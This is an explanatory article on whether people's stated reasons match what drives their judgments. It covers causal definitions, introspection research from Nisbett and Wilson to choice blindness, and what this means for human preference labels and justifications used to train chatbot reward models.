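# Whether people's stated reasons reflect what actually drives their judgments

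## What a stated reason claims, and how it can be wrong

People can usually give reasons for their judgments. A manager can say why one candidate got the job, and a doctor can say why a scan looked suspicious. Psychologists have long studied whether such reasons match what actually produced the judgment. The question now also matters in practice, because developers train AI systems on human choices and often collect people's explanations for them. A *stated reason* is whatever a person gives as the basis of a judgment, whether it is a sentence, a marked passage, a set of ratings or a rule.

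A rater comparing chatbot answers for a dataset might see two answers to a user's question about the first Moon landing, one two sentences long and the other five paragraphs. The rater might pick the longer one and write that it is "more accurate".

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with more than 40,000 pairs of answers and over 6,400 raters. Each rater recorded which answer was better and by how much, then had to justify the choice in a sentence or two, avoiding phrases like "I think that". Under the instructions, correctness mattered far more than length, which normally was not supposed to affect the choice, though raters were to lean slightly towards the shorter answer in a tie. About half of the justifications (49.4%) contain a word that the team counted as a sign of correctness, such as "accurate", and 31.2% contain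 a word about length or detail. So "more accurate" is a very common sort of reason for raters to give, and the instructions encourage it.

### What makes something a driver

A *driver* of a judgment is a feature of the situation that, if changed with all else fixed, would change the judgment or its probability. The idea comes from theories that define a cause as something that can be changed in order to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Low readings accompany storms because air pressure affects both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. The change has to be "surgical", meaning that it can influence the effect only through the feature being changed. To test whether length drove the rater's choice between the Moon answers, someone would have to lengthen one of them without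 making it more informative or more confident in tone, and then see whether the choice changed.

In symbols, let Y be 1 if the rater picks answer A and 0 otherwise, let L be the length of A, and let b stand for everything else about the situation. The effect of length is the difference between two expected values:

E[Y | do(L = long), b] − E[Y | do(L = short), b]

The "do" means that somebody set the length rather than just observed it. If the difference is not zero, length is a driver. The b matters because the same padding might change a rater's choice when two answers are otherwise alike but have no effect when one of them puts the landing in 1972. A choice can have several drivers, and an absence can be one of them. On this account, a gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, and a missing caveat can cause a rater to reject an answer.

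Counting how often the longer answer wins can't show whether length drives such choices, because longer answers are so often also better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare AI-written legal documents of deliberately different quality, and in 99.3% of the pairs the better document was also the longer. They then had the model write a new version of the weaker document, aiming to make it longer than the better one by as much as it had previously been shorter. When 12 of the lawyers judged their own earlier pairs again, the better document's win rate over 300 judgments fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

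A simple model can estimate the contribution of length from that drop. Suppose the win rate was 50 + Q + L before the change and 50 + Q − L after it, where L is now the contribution of length in percentage points and Q is the contribution of everything else. Then L is 13.3 points and Q is 7.0, so in this model length accounts for roughly two thirds of the better document's lead over 50%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention did not isolate length. A longer memo may hold more useful analysis, and a freshly written one may differ in other ways. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the drop of about 11 to 41 points.

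Evidence from chatbot comparisons is more mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that raters in several data collections tended to choose the longer answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found the same with clinical answers, though the longer ones were not always better on safety-critical quality. But in the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen and rejected answers were almost the same length, averaging 956 and 940 characters. These results only show which answers won, and a small average gap is possible even if length helped on some questions and hurt on others. Length is therefore a plausible but unproven driver of the Moon rater's choice.

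Length can also affect a judgment through the reason the rater gives. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They varied the length of the accompanying explanation from about nine words to a median of 64 to 115, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, people scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. Tone may have a similar effect, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that an answer's assertiveness skewed raters' judgments of its errors.

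If something like this happened to the Moon rater, "more accurate" correctly describes how the longer answer looked to them. That impression would then have led to their choice, even though the answer's actual accuracy may have made no difference. The stated reason leaves out where the impression came from.

### Omission, misstatement and lying

A stated reason can be wrong by *omission*, when it leaves out a driver, or by *misstatement*, when it names something that was not a driver. Suppose both Moon answers contain no factual errors and length alone determined the rater's choice. The rater's sentence then omits length and wrongly names accuracy. If accuracy also counted, so that a wrong date in the longer answer would have made it lose, the sentence omits length but misstates nothing. A rater who wrote "longer and more accurate" when only length had mattered would make a misstatement but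 no omission.

By this standard, almost every stated reason omits something. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) points out that everyday explanations are necessarily incomplete. A rater comparing two answers doesn't write that both were in English, though the choice would probably have changed if one had been in Finnish. An omission matters when knowing the missing factor would change what somebody does with the reason. For example, a developer deciding whether to make a chatbot's answers longer would want to know whether length affected the rater's choice.

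Lying is different from being wrong, because it depends on what the rater believes. A rater who skimmed both answers, knowingly chose the longer one and wrote "more accurate" to get past a quality check is lying, but a sincere rater can write the same false words. A liar's stated reason can even be true by accident, if an error in the shorter answer caused the choice but the rater thought length did. Psychologists use the word *confabulation* for a sincere explanation of one's own choice that isn't based on knowledge of what caused it, and a confabulation can also be true by luck. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson pressed the possibility of sincere error in 1977. Such error is much harder to detect than lying, since the rater has nothing to hide.

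### Four readings of one sentence

So far "more accurate" has been a claim about causes, but it doesn't have to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates three questions that people ask with the word "reason": what favours an action, what the person thought favoured it, and what explains it. A government might tax sugary drinks because some of its members own shares in a low-sugar rival, but the benefit to children's health would still be a good reason for the tax. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona, as he sees it, is that she was unfaithful. She was faithful, so nothing justifies the killing, but his false belief explains it.

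The rater's sentence is similarly ambiguous. The rater could be reporting a cause of the verdict, justifying it to other people, pointing to evidence sufficient for it, or expressing what they value. The sentence can be true on any one of these readings and false on the other three.

A rater who says they chose the longer answer because it was more accurate can be right about the cause and still be wrong in other ways. Suppose the shorter answer misspells Buzz Aldrin's name, and the rater would have chosen it had the spelling been right. Accuracy affected the choice in this one small respect. But the longer answer gives the wrong year, which the rater missed, so it is the less accurate of the two and the stated reason fails as a justification. A second reader who saw only the two spellings would not think them enough to settle which answer was more accurate. The rater also may not care about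 accuracy, and may only be following instructions.

A justification, by contrast, is sound if the longer answer really is more accurate and that is a good reason to prefer it. A rater can give a sound justification even if they chose purely by length, had no interest in accuracy, or could not point to a passage that shows the difference because the short answer's error can't be spotted without a reference book. This reading arguably best fits the NVIDIA dataset, where raters had to "justify" a ranking without referring to themselves. A rater who gives a sound justification there has done what the form required, even if something else decided the choice.

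Sometimes a rater marks a *highlight*, the set of words they offer as evidence for a label. Suppose a rater highlights a confident paragraph about the lander's fuel reserves, and anyone who read only that paragraph would also judge the longer answer more accurate. The evidence is sufficient in the sense that it leads other readers to the same verdict. But the fuel figures may be wrong, and the rater may have chosen the longer answer before reaching them, without regard to accuracy. Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain a label, because it doesn't show how the evidence leads to the label. Researchers can measure whether a highlight is sufficient or necessary for a judgment, but a good score does not establish why the rater made that judgment.

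A stated reason can also express a person's values, even when it is wrong about the answers and about what caused the choice. Suppose a rater calls one answer "more accurate" when both are equally accurate, no passage in either suggests otherwise, and length made the difference. The reason still expresses something true about the rater if they want chatbots to get their facts right and would be dismayed to learn what happened. Whether they would stand by the reason after learning the real cause is a question of *endorsement*, which needs separate evidence.

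### What developers do with the choice and the reason

The rater's record of which answer is better is a *preference label*. Developers collect labels by the thousand and fit a *reward model* to them, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

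P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences.

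That formula doesn't include the rater's sentence. If length swayed the choices, the scores will tend to rise with length, no matter how many raters wrote "more accurate". When the longer answer is nearly always the better one, as in the lawyers' original pairs, a score that rewards length will fit the labels about as well as one that rewards quality.

Wang and colleagues fitted reward models of this kind to their labels and analysed the justifications separately. Other projects train on the reasons themselves. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses written human critiques as a training signal, and *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) builds people's safety justifications into the preference label. Researchers also use highlights and written explanations as extra training data, or as an answer key for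 grading machine-generated explanations.

The value of people's highlights as an answer key depends on what they were asked to mark, and Tan found that the instructions vary a good deal. For film reviews, one team asked for the most important words that "would tell someone to see the movie", which suggests persuading a stranger, while another asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment, which suggests taking an inventory. Neither team asked people which words had influenced their own judgment, so the highlights don't obviously record what caused it.

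In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the procedure's more basic assumption that the rater has a preference and that the task captures it. They think this is reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but much less so for contested or value-laden questions. The Moon rater may have had no preference until they had to give one on the form. Something would still have caused the choice, but there would have been no settled preference for the stated reason to describe.

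### Why one choice rarely reveals its driver

Finding out whether length influenced this rater would require knowing what the same rater would have chosen at the same moment if someone had shortened the longer answer, which nobody can observe. Showing the rater a shortened version the next day comes close, but by then the rater may remember the first version or be in a different mood.

Choices are also noisy. Suppose that extra length raises the chance of picking an answer from 50% to 65%, and that it never makes a rater reject an answer they would otherwise have picked. Of every 65 raters who pick the longer answer, 50 would have picked it anyway and 15 picked it because of its length. All 65 may give "more accurate" as their reason, and then we couldn't tell from their labels or reasons which 15 were swayed by length.

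Researchers get around this by using random variation across people or many choices by one person. Steyvers and colleagues showed each question to different people, with roughly equal numbers seeing each length of explanation, so they could attribute a difference in average confidence to the explanations. This measures the effect on the group but can't identify which individuals were affected. The alternative is to give one person many pairs whose features vary, and to estimate from the choices how strongly each feature influences that person, a quantity called a *decision weight*. This gives a result about an individual, provided that the person's weights stay reasonably steady across the pairs. The study in which lawyers returned to their own earlier pairs falls somewhere in between. Even there the finding is a change in a rate, and when a particular lawyer switched sides, the cause may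 have been length or simply second thoughts.

Researchers can therefore usually show omission or misstatement only across a set of reasons, not in a particular one. An experiment could show that many of a thousand "more accurate" notes leave out the influence of length, without showing that the Moon rater's note is one of them. Occasionally, a single reason can be shown to be wrong. If the rater had praised the longer answer for stating the exact minute of the landing, but neither answer stated it, that detail could not have influenced the rating, although the rater's mistaken belief that it was there might have.

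## Whether people can observe the causes of their own choices

It seems natural to ask the person who made a choice why they made it, since nobody else was inside their head at the time. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that this advantage is largely an illusion. They doubted that people have *introspective access* to the causes of their judgments, meaning knowledge of their own mental processes that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. Their argument has three steps:

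1. People are often wrong about what caused their judgments, even when they noticed the thing that influenced them and somebody asks about it within minutes or seconds.
2. Their answers closely resemble the guesses of outsiders who have only read a description of the situation.
3. The best explanation is that both groups draw on the same shared theories about what usually causes what, and that neither is observing a mental process.

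A person might say they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that this person has asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, come up with a sensible answer, and quickly checked that the people they most dislike weren't there.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people are sometimes right about the causes of their judgments. If a stranger hits a man and walks off, the man will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow. They expect reports to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals, or when a profession teaches its members what to look for, as with stockbrokers or car mechanics. But they don't count this accuracy as evidence of introspective access, because anyone who knew the same rules could have given the same answer.

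### The evidence that people get causes wrong

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 shoppers which pair was the best quality, and why. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

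In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some chosen to make a particular answer to a later question more likely. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make students say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. Students gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide", and some may have been right, since about half of those who gave the target answer would have given it anyway.

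When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had really been influenced. The result ranged from 0% for some target words, where nobody reported the influence, to 244% for others, where far more students reported an influence than had probably experienced one.

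A third study seemed to show people reversing cause and effect. Half the students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent was warm and enthusiastic, and half watched one in which he was rigid and distrustful. Most who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Students denied that their overall liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold interview said instead that these features had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson describe all three features as essentially the same in both interviews, which is easier to accept for his appearance than for his mannerisms.

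People also named influences that apparently had no effect. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, some a description of the baby, and some both. Ratings of the extract's emotional impact differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, whichever passage was missing. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said that it had increased the impact. They may have been wrong, but if the drowning alone pushed most ratings near the top of the scale, the crib passage could have increased the impact without noticeably raising the ratings.

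Nisbett and Wilson say they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They add that they chose badly. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no influence turned out to matter, so their predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Even so, the studies aren't a representative sample of everyday choices. Nisbett and Wilson say that subjects were "virtually never accurate", which is worse than people would do by tossing a coin. The experiments therefore show that people can be sincerely and badly wrong, but they don't show how often people are wrong when they explain ordinary decisions.

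### Whether the shoppers were wrong

The shoppers didn't mention position, but critics dispute whether this shows that they failed to observe their own thinking. In 1978 Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that denies people access to them. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon identify a problem with experiments that give different people different versions of a situation. Participants can't remember why they behaved differently from another group, because they never made that comparison. Someone who read one version of the Updike extract could not observe how the other would have felt. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm describes the inference that critics dislike, in which people fail to identify what the experimenter changed and the experimenter concludes that they don't understand their own behaviour.

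This is a good reason not to treat every such error as a failure of introspection, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to rely on people's reasons. A driver, as defined earlier, is the kind of cause that shows up when somebody compares two versions of a situation. If people can't remember such causes, they have to infer them, as Nisbett and Wilson said they did.

Newell and Shanks defended the shoppers more directly in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), building on an argument by Smith and Miller. The shoppers usually looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers the pair in front of her as long as it seems no worse than the previous one. Because the stockings are identical, this rule leads her to choose the rightmost pair without thinking about position. If she says she chose on quality, she has described her rule correctly.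 Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person.

Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested something similar, that shoppers hold off on the first items they see out of a habit of shopping around. The rule may well explain much of the effect, but it can't explain all of it, because a shopper who followed it strictly would never pick the leftmost pair, and some did. To exclude this explanation, the researchers would have had to ask shoppers whether they had compared each pair with the one before, and they didn't.

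Even if Newell and Shanks are right, position was still a driver, because rearranging the stockings would have changed which pair many shoppers chose. The shopper who praised the quality of her pair was also wrong about the stockings, since all four pairs were identical. But like the Moon rater, she may have described her own impression correctly without saying where it came from.

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, December 2025), another defence of introspection, argues that sceptics misread the stocking case. They expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself. The paper adds that they confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or recalling it afterwards. If this is right, a shopper could be fully aware of deciding and still not know what caused her choice. But this protects introspection only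 by setting aside the question the interviewers asked, which was why she chose that pair.

Newell and Shanks also set out requirements for testing whether someone is aware of an influence. The test should ask about information that was relevant to the decision, and should take place during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards. It should give people the same cues they had when deciding, and it shouldn't be distorted by things like the wish to look sensible. The stocking study arguably also fails the last requirement, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

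Newell and Shanks reviewed several areas of research and concluded that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) worried that unwary readers would decide there were no such influences at all, and Sher and Winkielman (2014) thought the review understated the evidence for them. A poor test of awareness can't establish that the shoppers were unaware of what influenced their choices, but it also gives no reason to think they were aware of it.

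### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson also relied on an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered room, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. People soon found the easier solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and Maier then told them to find a different one. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one of the cords swinging as he wandered around the room. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

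When Maier asked where the idea had come from, people said things like "It just dawned on me". One of them, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord before he gave the real hint, which was a swinging cord. Maier had established that the twirling didn't help anyone solve the problem, but they all said it had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

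Ericsson and Simon thought that results like these mostly showed the limits of asking people afterwards. In their model, people hold what they are attending to briefly in short-term memory. They can report it at the time, or report whatever they recall of it later. If they can't recall it, they tend to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon point out, as other writers had tended not to, that everyone in Maier's study who described reaching the solution in more than one step also reported the hint, while those who said it came to them in a single step did not remember the hint. So the thought that linked the hint to the solution may have been forgotten before Maier asked. That would explain why people forgot the swinging cord, but not why they credited the twirling weight. Crediting the weight looks much more like the plausible guesswork that Nisbett and Wilson describe.

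Ericsson and Simon put more trust in *think-aloud protocols*, which are records of people saying whatever is on their mind during a task, ideally without stopping to explain it. Reports that people give during a task can match their behaviour very closely. In one experiment, people sorted illustrated cards into piles and stated the rule they were following on each trial. They put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that people can report a rule they are deliberately applying, but not that they would notice an influence they weren't attending to.

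Ericsson and Simon's model implies that people who think aloud will leave out much of their thinking. When people recognise a face, or do something they have practised many times, only the result reaches short-term memory, so they have no intermediate steps to report. Experts may therefore be able to say less than beginners about how they reach a judgment. Asking people to explain their thinking as they work can also change what they do. In one study, clinical psychologists who had to explain their judgments took two or three times as long as when they worked silently, and appeared to weigh the information differently.

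Still, talking during a decision seems to reveal more than talking about it later. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports made during decisions contained more material and gave more insight into the steps involved. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for this, writing that their studies couldn't show that people would *never* be accurate, for instance if someone interrupted them mid-thought or coached them in introspection. Their claim was about the ordinary practice of asking people for reasons after they have decided, which is when the raters in the NVIDIA dataset gave theirs.

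### Where content ends and process begins

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own history, sensations and focus of attention, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They call all of this *content*, but say that people may have no access to the *process* that turns one piece of content into another.

Critics found the line between mental content and mental processes hard to draw. Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes they claimed people can't report. Ericsson and Simon noticed that the items Nisbett and Wilson listed as content were exactly what people can report under Ericsson and Simon's own model. The psychologist Peter White wrote in 1987 that nobody had yet clearly defined the distinction, and that this was one reason the original claim couldn't be tested. In *How something can be said about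 telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote White's assessment at length and cite his review from the following year as a careful summary of a debate that had become thoroughly inconclusive.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that this was only an intermediate result, and that he still couldn't say how he had retrieved his uncle's name. The reply is reasonable, but they could have made the same objection to any answer he gave. If every step a person reports counts as mental content rather than process, then "process" just means whatever the person hasn't reported, and the claim that people can't report their mental processes is true by definition.

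A fairer test would choose a mental process in advance and check whether people's reports match it. Reyes and Sackur (2018), in *Introspection during short-term memory scanning*, did this with a memory task. They showed 18 people a sequence of six consonants, then asked which of two letters from it had come later. People answer faster when the correct letter is nearer the end of the list, which suggests that they search backward from the end. After each answer, participants estimated how many letters they had mentally scanned. They reported scanning fewer when the correct letter was nearer the end, consistent with the response times.

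Participants might have based their estimates on how long they took. Response time accounted for about two thirds of the relation between the letter's position and their estimates, but position was still related to the estimates after the researchers controlled for response time. So people seem to have had some information about the search itself, or about something closely related, such as how difficult it felt. This counts against the claim that all mental processes are beyond introspection. But scanning six letters is very different from judging job candidates, so the result doesn't establish that people can know why one candidate seemed better than another.

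### Comparing actors with observers

Nisbett and Wilson avoided arguments about definitions by comparing *actors*, the people who made a judgment, with *observers*, who only hear about the situation. If actors identify the causes of their judgments more accurately than observers do, they must know something observers don't. Otherwise, there is no need to suppose they have any special source of knowledge.

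Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file about a woman applying to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Copies varied in whether they described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, mentioned a serious car accident, or had her spill coffee over the interviewer's desk. A fifth factor was whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how each factor had affected each rating. A separate group of observers never saw a file and only answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

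The table gives the correlations between these answers, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers and observers gave very similar answers. Both were right about intelligence, where the observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects, and both did badly on everything else. Nisbett and Wilson took this as the strongest possible support for their view. They proposed counting a correct report as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

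The correlations are too imprecise to support so strong a conclusion, because each is based on the average effects of only five factors. If we treat those five as a sample of the things that might have influenced the readers, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests, and when reanalyzing this one found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes.

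Averages can also hide accurate self-reports. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every reader correctly reported how it affected them. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be close to zero, so comparing them would not show how accurate the individual reports were.

A tie between actors and observers is hard to interpret because the two may reach the same answer by different means, as when one person looks at a clock and another hears the church bells. In judgments of intelligence, the observers were so accurate that the actors could hardly have done better.

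Finding that actors explain their own behavior more accurately than observers do would be more informative, and Newell and Shanks cite several later studies that found this. But actors could have this advantage without observing their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson point out that a person might know from experience that they loathe strangers who slap them on the back. That knowledge would help them explain their reaction to such a stranger better than an observer who lacked it could. The point is fair, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute almost any advantage to information only the actor has.

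Researchers tried to separate these possibilities in the 1980s, without much success. White argued in 1980 that remembering the relevant events makes people's reports more accurate. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed White's data and found no evidence for this. Johansson and colleagues describe how this line of research stalled. They went on to study the reasons people give after an experimenter has secretly swapped their choice.

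Nisbett and Wilson had already suggested a better comparison, asking a stockbroker how much weight they gave each piece of information about a stock and how much they think a neighbouring stockbroker gives it. If the first answer predicts the stockbroker's own decisions better than the second, the stockbroker knows something about themselves beyond the general rules of the trade. The test needs many decisions from the same person, as in Morris and colleagues' (2025) work on decision weights. The test still wouldn't show whether the stockbroker had observed themselves deciding or had learned their own habits from past decisions.

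A report can also be true even if it fails the actor-observer test. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, readers correctly reported what had affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but people who had never opened her file could have given the same answer.

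## Choice blindness: giving reasons for a choice one did not make

Researchers who compared actors with observers could rarely be sure that a particular reason was wrong. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues found a way to collect reasons that ought to be wrong. They let people choose between two things, secretly swapped the chosen one for the rejected one, and asked people why they had picked it. *Choice blindness* is the failure to report such a swap.

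### The face experiment

Each participant saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On six of the trials, the experimenter then showed them the chosen photograph again and asked why they had chosen it. Participants knew they would sometimes be asked this, but not when. On three of those six trials, the experimenter used a trick with doubled cards to show them the photograph they had just rejected instead.

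People objected at the time on only 13% of the swapped trials. Johansson and colleagues report in their 2006 paper that the total was no more than 26%, even counting people who said afterwards that something had been wrong. When the researchers asked participants who had reported no swaps whether they would notice one in such an experiment, 84% said they would.

Some of the explanations can't have been right. One participant said "I chose her because I love blondes" after choosing a dark-haired woman. Other explanations are harder to judge, because someone who praises a woman's "nice eyes" may be remembering the face they really chose, which may have had nice eyes too.

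The researchers had expected people to sound vaguer, less certain and less enthusiastic when they explained a choice they hadn't made. In the 2005 study, judges who didn't know which explanations were which found no such differences. For the 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people and compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations given after swaps that participants didn't report. Some participants answered in about 20 words, and the experimenter encouraged others to keep talking for up to a minute.

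The team then measured more than 30 features of what people had said, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, pronouns and word length. It found two differences, both in the longer explanations. People explaining a real choice used slightly more nouns (8.9% of their words against 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). With so many comparisons, chance could easily produce two differences of this size, and neither appeared when the team checked the explanations from 2005. The same methods found more than twenty differences between the explanations of men and women, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

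### From faces to moral and political opinions

In a commentary printed with the paper by Johansson and colleagues, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that people don't care much which of two strangers is more attractive. They suggested trying the same swap on moral decisions, which they expected to be harder to manipulate. Johansson's team replied that they had already moved on to testing choices of jam and tea in a supermarket. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed at most a fifth of the swaps while tasting, and fewer than half in total, including those they reported later.

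To test moral judgments, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of the statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now found their rating beside a statement that it should be permitted to. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what the person had intended.

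Participants corrected 41% of these reversals on the spot. The share detected rises to 47% if we include cases where they said afterwards that something had felt wrong. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and three judges who didn't know participants' original views found that 53% argued clearly for the opposite view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was more extreme, but they still accepted about a third of reversals at the ends of the scale, where a 1 became a 9.

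That answers Moore and Haggard better than the jam study did. But people had good reason to accept the reversed statements, because the marks beside them were in their own handwriting. Those who made corrections nearly always said that they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Trusting a written record over a memory from a few minutes earlier is fairly sensible, and would normally be right.

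### Whether a swapped choice changes later attitudes

People who argue for an opinion they don't hold might talk themselves into it. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked voters for their voting intention and their views on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. On average, participants discussed four altered answers and corrected about one of them (22%). The experimenter and participant then added up the answers. In 92% of cases the total favoured the coalition the participant had opposed, and all of these people accepted it as their own.

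Afterwards, participants marked their voting intention again on a 100-millimetre line running from one coalition to the other. On average, they moved 15.9 mm towards the side the false total favoured. A control group of 47 people who saw their real totals moved 1.7 mm.

Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of the voters were willing to consider changing sides, but only 10% switched from one coalition to the other. Another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, so about 29% abandoned the side they had started on, at least for a few minutes. The 48% also includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who went from undecided to decided. Those who moved may not have persuaded themselves by arguing. They had just seen apparent proof that their own opinions matched the other side's programme, and a reasonable voter might take that into account.

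The same trick barely changed how people intended to vote in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, sent trained magicians onto the streets of Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential run-off. The 56 people they tested explained 131 altered answers and noticed 40% of the alterations. Nobody who started with a preferred candidate abandoned that candidate. In an online version with 3,106 people, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

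One explanation is that the Swedish researchers used a sliding scale, which can register a slight weakening of support, while the Argentine researchers asked people to name a candidate. But that can't account for the Swedes who switched sides. Rieznik and colleagues point to how polarised the Argentine election was. Participants told them that they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the questions had missed what mattered most to them. Many of the Swedes whose votes didn't change gave similar reasons. It seems people can defend a false record of their opinions without basing their vote on it.

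A study in Singapore followed people for longer. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people choose between faces on a computer, then rate the attractiveness of each face separately about six minutes later. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again after about two weeks. The table shows how much higher people rated the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

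| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the face they had chosen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the face they had rejected | 0.38 | 0.55 |

People liked a face more after explaining why they had chosen it, even if they had actually rejected it. But on average they still preferred their original choice after a swap, and two weeks later the effect of the swap had disappeared. Taya and colleagues also point out that in earlier studies that had found such an effect, people always rated the supposedly chosen face first, so the order of the ratings might have produced the effect.

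### Raters who explained the wrong chatbot answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the kind of work the Moon rater was doing. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of these choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the rater to justify the choice. For four of those ten choices, the page showed the answer the rater had rejected. Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

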